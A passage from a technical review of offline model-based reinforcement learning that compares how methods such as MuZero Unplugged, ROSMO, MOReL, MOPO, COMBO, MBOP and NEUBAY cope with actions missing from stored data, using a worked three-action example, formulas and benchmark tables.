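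The prior that provides this protection would also keep the search from finding C if C were really worth 0.9. Standard MuZero weakens the protection by adding noise to the prior at the root, which makes the search more likely to visit actions that the prior rates as unlikely.

The prior's restraint on the search can also weaken in Reanalyse, because the prior is trained to match the search's visit counts and the loss has no term that keeps it close to the recorded actions. If the search often visits an overrated action despite its low prior, training raises that prior, and the next search is more likely to try the action again.

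### Looking one step ahead

In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed a more cautious alternative to MuZero Unplugged called ROSMO. Because model errors build up with depth, it looks only one step ahead. For each action, it adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state, which gives an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$. It then subtracts the estimated value of the current state, $\hat V(s)$, and uses the difference to adjust the prior:

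$$p(a \mid s) \;\propto\; P(s,a)\,\exp\!\big(\hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)\big)$$

In the three-action example with equal priors and a prediction of 0.8 for C, this target gives C a probability of 43%, compared with 84% from the 50-simulation tree search described earlier. One such update does less damage, but the errors accumulate. If each target becomes the next prior, C reaches 95% after ten updates.

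ROSMO therefore adds a behaviour regulariser, which raises the probability of recorded actions whose estimated value is above average for the state. In the example, it raises the probability of B but can never do so for C, which has no records. But at the strength Liu and colleagues used, its effect would be weak, because B makes up only a tenth of the data. If the prediction for C stayed at 0.8, the policy would settle on choosing C about 92% of the time. If B made up nine-tenths of the data, that would fall to about 41%. This kind of regulariser works best when the good action is already common in the data.

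Liu and colleagues compared ROSMO with MuZero Unplugged on three small control tasks, using different fractions of data from DQN agents. ROSMO did better at every fraction, and MuZero Unplugged did poorly with 1% of the data. That is about 20 short games of Catch, ten attempts at Cart Pole and five at Mountain Car, so an agent has little data of any kind to learn from.

MuZero Unplugged also struggled in Catch when the researchers replaced half of the agent's actions with random ones during play. It scored 0.40, while ROSMO scored 0.92. Full tree search thus has trouble with random outcomes as well as missing data, which makes it harder to say why it lost a particular comparison.

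On 12 Atari games with the full data, ROSMO's interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) was 194%, compared with 151% for MuZero Unplugged. ROSMO reached 150% in about an hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. But Liu and colleagues had to build their own version of MuZero Unplugged, with a smaller network and 20 simulations per search, so the result doesn't show that ROSMO would beat the original 2021 agent. ROSMO scored higher in only seven of the 12 games. Its largest advantage was in Phoenix, where it scored 21,550 against 6,104.

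The researchers also ran ROSMO without its behaviour regulariser, which keeps the policy near recorded actions. The final scores were similar or slightly lower with the full Atari data, and clearly lower with 1% of it. The regulariser mattered more when there was less data, as one would expect if predictions for unrecorded actions became less accurate.

### Search during play but not during training

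*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) applied MuZero Unplugged to the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with at most 18 in the Atari games. An action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next action. The data contain about 3.5 billion steps from 1.4 million games between human players. Even if every step had a different action, the data would include fewer than one in $10^{16}$ of the possible actions.

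In preliminary experiments, training with tree search failed. The policy quickly collapsed to a few actions with high, overestimated values. Mathieu and colleagues then examined one improvement step at a time. They used tree search to improve a policy that imitated human players, trained a new network to copy the moves the search chose, and searched again from there. The second search played worse than both the first search and the new network without search. The researchers think the second search proposed actions unlike those in the data and overestimated their value.

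The overestimates must have come from the predicted states and their values, because the model in this study predicted policies and values but no intermediate rewards. A StarCraft player gets a reward only at the end of the game, for winning or losing.

Mathieu and colleagues solved the problem by using search only when the agent played. During training, the policy learned to imitate the human players and the value network learned to predict who would win. Since the agent never learned from its own searches, overestimating an action's value could lead to a bad move but could not change the prior for later moves. The search chose only the type of action and the delay before the next one, and the imitation policy chose the rest, including which units to use and where to send them.

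The agents played against the game's strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. They also received Elo ratings, which measure strength based on games against a fixed set of opponents.

| Agent | Wins against the built-in opponent | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 88% | 1380 |
| MuZero network without search | 92% | 1425 |
| MuZero network with search during play | 95% | 1578 |
| Offline actor-critic | 98% | 1548 |

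Search raised the MuZero network's rating by 153 points, enough that the network with search should win about 71% of games against the network without it. The searching agent had the highest rating of the reference agents and won 90% of its games against AlphaStar Supervised, an earlier imitation agent. A version of AlphaStar that had also learned by playing was rated 2968. It had a separate network for each of the game's three races and used several orders of magnitude more computing power, so the difference in data is not the only reason for its higher rating.

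The offline actor-critic, which improved its policy without search, showed a similar limit. It worked when its value estimates were for the human players' policy and stayed fixed. When the researchers let the estimates follow the new policy, its win rate rose at first and then fell. All the successful methods in the study took only one step of improvement from the human players' policy.

In Atari, by contrast, training with search raised the median score from 169.7% to 265.3%. Coverage is the most obvious difference, but StarCraft also hides much of the map, pits the agent against an unpredictable opponent and rewards it only at the end of the game. Any of these could make value estimates less reliable. Mathieu and colleagues also had the resources for only one training run in most settings.

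### Less data or fewer actions?

Shrinking a dataset makes its averages noisier and leaves more actions out. Suppose we keep ten of the 1,000 runs in the three-action example, chosen at random. There is a 35% chance that none of them uses B. If one record of B remains, the standard error of its average can be as large as 0.5, so the agent may still prefer A. If the agent then does badly, we can't tell from its score whether B was missing from the data or its recorded results were unlucky.

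All the experiments with 1% of the data have this problem, whether the agent was MuZero Unplugged, ROSMO or one of Agarwal and colleagues' value learners. The comparison between Atari and StarCraft has a different problem, because the games differ in more than the number of actions.

One result suggests that a small dataset can hurt performance by itself. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, Schrittwieser and colleagues had only 40 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each action is a single number, so 40,000 records should cover the possible actions fairly well, but MuZero Unplugged scored 343, while two methods that don't plan scored above 850. The researchers attribute the low score to overfitting, meaning the network fitted the peculiarities of a few examples. A smaller network scored 605 and a larger one 259, which supports their explanation.

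A direct test would compare deleting every record of one action with deleting the same number of records at random. None of the four MuZero studies did this. *Augmenting Offline RL with Unlabeled Data* (2024) ran a related test on data from a simulated hopping robot. It took one measurement of the robot's state at a time and removed the records in that measurement's most common range. Its method's scores changed only slightly. However, this test removed states, and the robot's actions may still appear in neighbouring states.

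MuZero learns from sequences of consecutive steps, and deleting single steps would leave holes in them. For this test, it would be cleaner to collect new data from an agent that is not allowed to use the action. The action would also need to affect the game, because some Atari games ignore certain buttons, and removing one of those would make missing actions look harmless.

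## What is lost by avoiding actions absent from the data?

An agent that avoids unseen actions can't be misled by a bad one that its predictor overrates, but it can't benefit from a good one either. Most methods for learning from stored data make this tradeoff in some form, but they differ in how strictly they exclude unseen actions and in what information they require to do so.

### Four ways to treat action C

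Suppose the reward predictor gives C a reward of 0.8, so an agent without any safeguard always takes C.

The agent could forbid the unseen action, C, by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others. A policy that chose A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would then choose A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75. The best remaining policy always takes B.

The agent could also assign unseen actions the lowest possible reward, which is 0 here. It again takes B, but this rule is slightly more flexible than a ban. Suppose a policy can't tell two equally common states apart. B is worth 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other, while C averages 0.9 in the first and has no records in the second. With the missing reward counted as 0, always taking C averages 0.45 and always taking B averages 0.40, so the agent takes C in both states. A ban would rule out C in the second state.

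A third response is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty and choose the action with the highest

$$\hat r(a) - \lambda\,u(a),$$

where $u(a)$ estimates how far the prediction could be from the truth and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For B, let $u$ be 0.05, the most its standard error can be. For C it has to be 0.8, because the prediction is 0.8 and the true mean could be 0. With $\lambda = 1$, B scores 0.45 and C scores 0, the lowest possible reward again. The agent chooses C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.4, or if some assumption about C justifies a smaller $u$.

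Finally, the agent could cap the total probability of unseen actions. With a cap of 10%, it takes B 90% of the time and C 10%. Since no reward is negative, the cap could be as high as 36% and the agent would still be sure of at least the behaviour policy's 0.32.

| Response | Policy | Earns if C is worth 0.9 | Earns if C is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Always C | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Forbid C | Always B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
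| Assign C the lowest reward | Always B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 1$ | Always B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 0.25$ | Always C | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cap C at 10% | 90% B, 10% C | 0.54 | 0.46 |

### Forbidding and capping in practice

Sachdeva and colleagues tested most of these responses on two datasets. The first, CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs in ten classes. An action names a class, and the reward is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy came from a network trained so briefly that it classified only 57% of test photographs correctly. To create unseen actions, they sharpened the network's probabilities by varying amounts and set every probability below 1% to zero. The second dataset described credit-card transactions. They discarded the fraud labels, used 20 of each transaction's measurements to describe the situation and treated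 the other eight as the rewards of eight actions.

Forbidding unseen actions did poorly on both datasets. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that the ban often removed the best action. This is plausible, because when the behaviour policy confidently misclassified a photograph, it could give the right class a probability below 1%. Forbidding unseen actions also gained the least from more data, as one would expect if missing actions were holding it back. Assigning them the lowest reward tended to do better than forbidding them, but usually did worse than capping, or than filling the gaps with a regression model's predictions.

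To apply a cap, the agent needs the policy's support divergence, which it can estimate by averaging $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_0(a \mid s)$ over the records and subtracting the result from 1. For the policy with 90% B and 10% C, this ratio is 0 for each record of A and 9 for each record of B. The average over all 1,000 records is 0.9, so the estimate is 0.1, which is the probability of C. The only old-policy probabilities this calculation uses are those stored with the recorded actions. A ban also needs the old policy at run time, to check which actions it could have taken.

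On CIFAR-10, the capped method's accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. Sachdeva and colleagues then made the regression model worse by withholding some of its inputs. Every method that relied on the model lost accuracy, but the capped method was unaffected because it does not use one. When the regression model was good, a method that combined its predictions with reweighted rewards also did well on both datasets.

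These results may not carry over to C, because a class missing for one photograph would still have had records for many others.

### Stopping at unknown actions

The tasks in those experiments end after one action. In longer tasks, an unseen action can also lead the agent into unfamiliar states. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by changing the simulated world in which the agent trains. It trains four dynamics models from different random starts. If any two models' predictions of the next state differ by more than a set threshold, MOReL marks the state-action pair as unknown. Unknown pairs lead to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where every step brings a low reward. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, staying in HALT forever gives a discounted total of −100.

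With unlimited data and perfect planning, Kidambi and colleagues prove that the agent falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. If $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 200, the whole range of possible values, when the best policy needs an unknown action immediately. It is 73 when the first one comes after 100 steps and 1.3 when it comes after 500. So stopping at unknown actions costs little if the best policy needs them only late in a run. Kidambi and colleagues also construct problems in which every offline method must lose an amount that grows with the time the best policy spends on missing pairs.

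The proof assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so it covers dynamics error but not reward error.

In simulated robots, MOReL did much better with data from a partly trained policy than with data from a random one. It scored 3,642 against 2,354 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 3,663 against 1,001 on the four-legged Ant. A random policy tries a wide range of actions, but its data probably lack the states that a robot reaches only once it can walk. So although Kidambi and colleagues present the comparison as a test of poor coverage, it is better evidence about missing states than about missing actions.

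### Charging for uncertainty

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward instead of ending the run. This applies the pessimistic rule from the one-state problem at every step of a simulated run. An agent can take a few risky actions and return to familiar states if the extra reward makes up for the penalties.

Their guarantee is

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\big\{J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\},$$

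where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that MOPO finds and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ that a policy $\pi$ accumulates in the learned model. It holds if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and if the agent finds the best policy under the penalised rewards.

The guarantee also sets a limit, because the guaranteed return is the highest that any policy has left after subtracting twice its uncertainty penalty. A policy with a high return therefore adds nothing to the guarantee if its penalty is also high. The original analysis is for known rewards, but Yu and colleagues note that it extends to unknown ones if $u$ also covers the error in the reward. In the three-action example, with $\lambda = 1$, B has $0.5 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.4$ left. C has only $0.9 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.7$ left even if it is worth 0.9. The guarantee is therefore 0.4 whatever C is really worth. C could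 raise it only if $u(C)$ were below 0.25, and only an assumption could justify a value that low.

Yu and colleagues reason that MOPO should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy, because that policy has a low uncertainty penalty. MOPO did not always manage this. On the Hopper data that mix expert and mediocre performance, it scored 23.7, while simple imitation scored 111.9, where 100 is expert level. Either one of the theorem's conditions failed or the behaviour policy's uncertainty penalty was not low.

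### When the uncertainty estimate is also a guess

The condition on $u$ is particularly hard to meet. MOPO trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts the next state and how much the outcome varies, and uses the largest predicted variation as $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". For an unseen action, the predicted variation is itself an extrapolation. If the results of A and B hardly varied, the networks learn to predict little variation, and they have no data to train them to predict more for C.

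Disagreement between networks, which MOReL uses, seems a better sign of missing data, but networks can also agree because they share an assumption. Suppose they are all straight-line predictors like the earlier one, where A, B and C are motor settings of 0, 0.5 and 1. Every network that fits A and B exactly will predict a reward of 0.7 for C. Because the networks agree, C gets no penalty and the agent chooses it, even though its true reward could be 0.1.

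In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MOPO's estimate, the predicted variation, with the model's actual error on two simulated robot tasks that require unfamiliar behaviour. They found that it did not predict the error accurately. They did not check disagreement this way. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the original MOPO work tried only predicted variation, and that later researchers tested other estimates within the same method.

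More recent papers are divided on ensembles. *UNIQ* (2026) calls disagreement among ensemble members a reliable indicator of uncertainty in regions unseen during training, but notes that its scale varies from task to task. It corrects the scale with conformal calibration, which generally compares predictions with known outcomes. Stored data contain no outcomes for C, so they cannot show whether the scale is right for C. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) accepts that uncertainty usually rises with prediction error outside the data, but warns that inaccurate estimates often make penalty methods perform worse.

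The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, is also hard to set. In theory the task determines it, but MOPO lets the user choose it because the estimate of $u$ may be too high or too low. According to the COMBO paper, researchers often choose such settings by running the agent in the real environment, which they can't do when they have only stored data.

### Lowering values without measuring uncertainty

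COMBO does without an uncertainty estimate. It trains a value network on both stored data and simulated rollouts, lowers the values of actions that appear in the rollouts and raises the values of recorded ones. If the values are in a table, each update subtracts

$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

from the usual target. Here $\rho$ is the share of rollout steps with that state-action pair, $d$ is its share of the stored data, $d_f$ is its share of the mixture used for training, and $\beta$ sets the strength.

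Suppose the policy in the three-action example always takes C, the training mixture is half stored data and half rollouts, and $\beta = 0.1$. C's value falls from 0.8 to 0.6, while B's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the agent switches to B. The policy now takes B more often than it appears in the data, so B's value falls to 0.34, while A's rises to 0.5. The rule compares shares and ignores the number of records, so at this strength it also lowers the value of B, which has been tried 100 times.

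Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that COMBO does not fall far below the behaviour policy if $\beta$ is large enough and certain other conditions hold. This safety guarantee does not imply that COMBO comes close to the best policy.

### Drawing candidates from recorded behaviour

A planner can also avoid unseen actions by never proposing them. *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) describes such a planner, MBOP. It first trains a network to imitate the behaviour policy. At each real step, MBOP simulates many short action sequences in the learned model, choosing each action by adding a little noise to the network's suggestion. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus an estimate of the rewards that would follow it, then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The agent carries out the first action of the averaged sequence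 and plans again.

In the three-action example, a planner that draws candidates from the behaviour policy never draws C, so the predicted reward for C doesn't affect its choice. With only a few draws, it may also miss B.

Planning on top of imitation can help a lot. With only 5,000 recorded steps of a task in which a cart swings up a pole, MBOP scored 803 and imitation alone scored 229. On a walking task, replacing the imitation network with random proposals made the planner worse.

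The next table shows average scores across three simulated robots for three kinds of data. "Medium" data come from one partly trained policy, "mixed" data from everything an agent recorded while learning, and "medium-expert" data largely from a mediocre policy and an expert one.

| Data | Imitation | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | MBOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 23.9 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 44.8 |
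| Mixed | 20.5 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 66.9 | 21.5 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 101.5 | 77.1 |

MBOP did worst on the mixed data, where MOPO did best. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold attribute MBOP's result to its reliance on the imitation network, which learns roughly the average recorded action for each state. If one recorded policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average action steers straight into it. MOPO was weak on medium data, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the actions. The scores come from the methods' own papers, with different tuning, so small differences mean little.

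### Loosening the restraint

Recent work still uses the older safeguards. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for real robots with a penalty like MOPO's. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs at unreliable actions and shows that this is equivalent to a version of MOReL in which the halting state has a reward of zero. Other work, such as *Beyond Penalization* (2026), tries to give up less by treating unseen actions selectively instead of penalising them all.

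*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* examines whether an agent can move further from the data if it does so in several steps. It starts from TD3+BC, which trains a policy to choose actions with high estimated values while keeping them close to the recorded ones, much as ROSMO's regulariser does. A setting $T$ determines how much weight the values get. The study replaces the policy with a chain of up to four. The first policy stays close to the recorded actions, each later one stays close to the policy before it, and the agent uses only the last. With four policies, each step gets a quarter of $T$.

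The study tested this on nine robot datasets, with four training runs for each setting.

| Weight on estimated values ($T$) | Average score, one step | Average score, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

In the middle range, the four-step agent scored about 11 points more than it did under tight restraint, while the one-step agent lost about 25 points. But the researchers chose the range boundaries after seeing the results, and beyond $T = 10$ the four-step agent did badly too.

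The small steps may not be the main reason for the gain. Keeping every later policy close to the first one, instead of to its predecessor, gave an average score 0.7 points higher. Another possible reason is that only the first policy supplies the actions used to train the value network. In a separate check, this policy stayed closer to the recorded actions than the one-step policy did, while the last policy moved further away. The agent may therefore be able to move further from the recorded actions because its values were learned from actions close to them. The study did not establish that those values were more accurate.

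Extra steps also sometimes hurt performance. With another method of learning values and extracting policies, one step did well on expert data for two of the robots, but performance collapsed with more steps.

### Planning with diffusion models at the moment of action

Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, predict the next state with a diffusion model, which generates an output by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. Their agent starts with a policy trained by ReBRAC, a method that keeps actions close to the recorded ones. At each real state, the agent simulates a few steps under this policy and adds up the predicted rewards and a value estimate for the final state. It then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to raise that total before taking an action.

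This raised ReBRAC's average score from 93.9 to 98.5 on 15 robot datasets and from 77.6 to 85.1 on six maze tasks. On nine of the robot datasets it averaged 94.4, compared with 42.1 for MOPO, 47.8 for MBOP and 72.9 for MOReL. ReBRAC, the starting policy, averages 88.6 alone on the same nine, so it accounts for most of that lead.

The planning step has no penalty for uncertainty. The starting policy, the short simulations and the small adjustments restrain it instead. When Deb and colleagues made larger or more frequent adjustments, the score rose further on the walking robot Walker2d. On Hopper, where a fall ends the run, the same changes could amplify errors in the model and the value estimates.

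Planning this way is also slow. Choosing an action took about 200 milliseconds with five simulated steps, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for the original policy. A version that generates each state in a single stage was much faster. In a separate comparison, it raised ReBRAC's average from 94.9 to 97.9.

*DPDP* (2026) instead loosens the restraint in the step that chooses actions. It builds on planners in which one diffusion model plans where to go next and another finds an action that leads there, using recorded behaviour as its default. DPDP replaces this default with a policy already improved using a value estimate. The agent can then prefer actions that were uncommon in the data, but it depends more on the value estimate being accurate for those actions.

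### Why an action is missing

The loss from avoiding actions absent from the data depends on how good those actions are, and the reason they are absent may help in judging that. Sachdeva and colleagues expect operators of real systems to avoid actions they believe are bad, because trying them would harm users. If those beliefs are right, an agent that avoids the same actions loses little.

Cautious methods can lose far more when the data were collected for a different purpose. Yu, Thomas and colleagues recorded a simulated cheetah learning to run, then recalculated the rewards as if its task had been to jump. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new rewards, while CQL, which trains only on recorded states, scored 741. MOReL, MOPO and COMBO, which can go beyond the recorded states, scored 3,229, 4,017 and 5,309. The gap was much smaller when the researchers made the same kind of change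 for the Ant robot, where the four methods scored between 2,473 and 2,777 and the best recorded run scored 2,312. Both datasets came from whole training runs and probably covered many actions, so the gains came largely from reaching new states.

A hospital's records may lack one treatment because doctors knew it was harmful and another because it wasn't yet available. An agent that avoids every treatment missing from the records protects patients from the first but also denies them the second, even if it is the best treatment.

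## When can an agent do well without having seen every action?

An agent can do well despite gaps in its data for two reasons. Some structure in the problem may let it accurately predict the rewards of unseen actions from recorded ones. Or the data may be so well chosen that the agent does well by staying within them, even if its reward predictions are wrong. Only accurate predictions can lead it to a better action that nobody has tried.

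### Working out C from A and B

Suppose that in the three-action example, A gives a patient one drug, B gives another and C gives both. Two features describe each action: $x_1$ is 1 if the patient gets the first drug and 0 if not, and $x_2$ does the same for the second drug. If the mean reward is linear in these features, then

$$r(a) = w_1 x_1(a) + w_2 x_2(a).$$

The records of A give $w_1 = 0.3$ and the records of B give $w_2 = 0.5$, so C must be worth 0.8. This prediction doesn't depend on a network's starting weights or other defaults. If rewards are equally noisy for all three actions, 900 records of A and 100 of B together are as informative about C as 90 records of C.

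This works whenever C's features are a weighted sum of the features of recorded actions. Here, neither A's features nor B's can be a multiple of the other's. If A and B were two doses of the same drug, no number of records would determine $w_2$, and C would be unknown again.

The conclusion also fails if the drugs interact. Suppose the true reward is

$$r(a) = 0.3\,x_1(a) + 0.5\,x_2(a) + w_{12}\,x_1(a)\,x_2(a).$$

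The last term is zero for both A and B, so every value of $w_{12}$ fits the data equally well. C is worth 0.9 if $w_{12}$ is 0.1, but only 0.1 if the drugs are harmful together and $w_{12}$ is −0.7. An agent that assumes a linear reward predicts 0.8 and chooses C in both cases, and more records of A and B only make it more confident in that prediction.

The linear formula also assumes that giving neither drug is worth 0. If untreated patients averaged 0.2, the first drug would add only 0.1 and the second 0.3, so C would be worth 0.6.

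Looser structure also helps when there are many actions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) gives each action its own parameters but links them through hidden factors that many actions share, such as product categories in a shop. With $n$ records, the learned policy's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, even if the behaviour policy never takes some actions. The two-world argument still holds because it concerns the worst possible world, whereas Aouali's guarantee is an average over problems that fit the model's assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, shared structure can mislead the agent, as Sachdeva and colleagues' regression model did when they withheld some of its inputs.

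### A new path made of recorded moves

In longer tasks, an agent can do something new without taking any unseen action. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) taught a simulated robot to circle a room counter-clockwise. The data came from a robot travelling between random points on a grid and contained no complete circle.

The data had no rewards for circling, so the researchers learned them from human judgements. A person looked at pairs of short recorded path segments and picked the one that looked more like the desired orbit. A network $\hat r(s)$ then learned a reward for each state $s$, chosen so that the preferred segments had higher totals. For two segments $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the predicted probability that the person prefers $\tau_j$ is

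$$\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}.$$

This probability is 73% if $\tau_j$'s total is higher by 1 and 95% if it is higher by 3. To save effort, the program queried pairs on which several such networks disagreed.

The researchers then labelled every recorded step with its learned reward and trained a policy with advantage-weighted regression. This method imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected. The resulting policy kept circling the room. In a user study, all six participants taught nearly the same orbit.

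The evidence for the orbit is a set of pictures of the robot's paths, but Shin and colleagues measured a similar result on a cart with a swinging pole. They recorded 1,000 runs of random actions, each 200 steps long, and used them to teach three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Average steps per run in the data | Average steps per run after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole upright | 23 | 111 |
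| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

These agents build new sequences from moves that were probably all in the data. Advantage-weighted regression trains only on recorded actions, and the reward network takes only the state as input, so it never has to score an action. The experiments give good evidence that an agent can outperform every run in its data, but no evidence that it can predict the reward of an unseen action.

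### Crossing a door that no recorded path crosses

A dynamics model can sometimes generalise to an action it has not seen in a given state, if the action works the same way in other states. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* with an agent that moves a dot around a map. Each action moves the dot a short distance in some direction.

The planner PLDM encodes an image of the map as an internal state and predicts how each displacement changes it. To reach a goal, it searches for a sequence of displacements whose predicted states are as close as possible to the encoded goal. It carries out the first displacement and then plans again. PLDM uses the distance to the goal instead of a reward predictor, so only the dynamics model has to generalise.

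In one test, the map had two rooms with a door between them, and the agent had 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. Sobal and colleagues used 3 million recorded steps to train PLDM and five methods that don't plan. They then repeated the test with an equally large dataset in which no path went through the door.

| Method | Success with good data | Success with no path through the door |
|---|---|---|
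| PLDM (planning) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| The other four methods | 86.0% to 96.4% | 8.4% to 26.3% |

PLDM lost more than half of its successes, though it did better than four of the other methods. HILP lost none. It learns an internal map in which distances reflect the number of steps between states, along with a policy that can move in any direction on that map. So planning was neither necessary for getting through the door nor the best way to do it.

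Planning did help when the maze walls changed. The researchers trained the six methods on a few maze layouts and tested them on new ones. PLDM generalised best, and they rated the other five as poor. A likely reason is that the images show the walls, so a dynamics model can learn that walls block movement and apply this in any maze, while a policy may learn routes that work only in the training mazes.

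In all these tests, the agent could learn what a displacement does from records of the same displacement in other places. A dataset with no leftward moves would be a much harder test, because the model would have to infer the effect of moving left from moves in other directions.

### Many plausible models and a memory

If the value of C can't be inferred from the data, the agent can still plan to test C once it starts acting. Suppose C always pays 0.9 or always pays 0.1, both equally plausible, and the agent will act 100 times. On average C is worth 0.5, the same as B, so an agent without memory has an expected reward of 0.5 per action however it mixes the two. An agent with memory can try C once and then keep whichever action is better. It averages 0.9 per action if C is good and 0.496 if C is bad, or about 0.70 overall.

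The agent that Ni and colleagues tested on two slot-machine arms worked in this way, and they extended the method to simulated robots under the name NEUBAY. A fully pessimistic agent looks for the policy that does best in the worst model $m$ that fits the data. NEUBAY looks for the policy with the best average over plausible models:

$$\text{pessimistic: } \max_\pi \min_m J(\pi, m) \qquad\qquad \text{NEUBAY: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_m\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

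To approximate this average, the researchers train 100 models on the same data. Each simulated rollout uses one of them from start to finish. The policy's input doesn't identify the model, but it includes a memory of earlier states, actions and rewards, so the policy can learn to infer from them how the current model behaves and adapt.

NEUBAY has no penalty for uncertainty, so it relies on the long rollouts described earlier to keep its value estimates from growing too high. A rollout stops only when the models' predictions differ more than they do on any recorded step. Layer normalisation inside the models helped make such long rollouts possible. Without it, predicted states on one robot dataset grew out of control after about ten steps.

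Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with pessimistic methods on 33 datasets. For the last two groups in the table, the comparison is with the best method that uses a learned model.

| Task group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
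| Steering a four-legged robot through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It did best where pessimism helps least, ranking among the top methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage. It did worst on narrow data.

Neither using a penalty nor leaving it out is best on every dataset. On the 12 datasets in the first group, a small penalty hardly changed NEUBAY's average, and the strongest penalty lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on Hopper's medium data, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8. The researchers chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running it in the real environment.

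Memory mattered less for the robots than the slot-machine example might suggest. Without it, the average fell from 80.1 to 75.8 in the first group but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 in the second. Rollout length had a much larger effect, so most of NEUBAY's success on these robots probably doesn't come from trying unseen actions and remembering the results. But memory was essential in the four mazes where NEUBAY ever succeeded. Without it, the average there fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

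Ni and colleagues also prove a theorem in favour of averaging, but it shows only that for some dataset and some set of plausible models, the averaging policy beats the worst-case policy by a certain margin with some positive probability. It assumes that the true model is among the plausible ones. The proof uses two actions, one of them rare in the data, and assumes that the rare action is better in the true world. The rare action must have a probability above zero, because at zero the theorem's measure of coverage would be infinite. The theorem therefore covers a rare action like B, but not an unseen one like C.

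For C, the range of plausible values comes from the default outputs of the 100 networks. If all of them happen to predict that C is worse than B, nothing leads the policy to try C, even if C is worth 0.9. The method helps only if the agent acts repeatedly in the same environment and sees its rewards, and if some bad tries are acceptable.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

Agents can also score well with useless reward labels. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained five existing methods on robot datasets after replacing the recorded rewards. One version set every reward to zero, another used random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third reversed the sign of the true rewards.

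The next table shows the scores of ATAC, a pessimistic method, on Hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. "Random" data come from a policy that acts at random. The data with wrong rewards also leave out the steps in which the robot fell, so the table includes a test with the true rewards and the same steps removed.

| Training | Random data | Medium data | Mixed data |
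|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 5.6 | 84.8 | 101.5 |
| True rewards, falls removed | 18.8 | 88.1 | 99.4 |
| Zero rewards | 22.6 | 94.0 | 65.7 |
| Random rewards | 18.4 | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| Reversed rewards | 30.5 | 91.5 | 48.1 |
| Imitation | 3.6 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| Behaviour policy | 1.2 | 44.3 | 15.0 |

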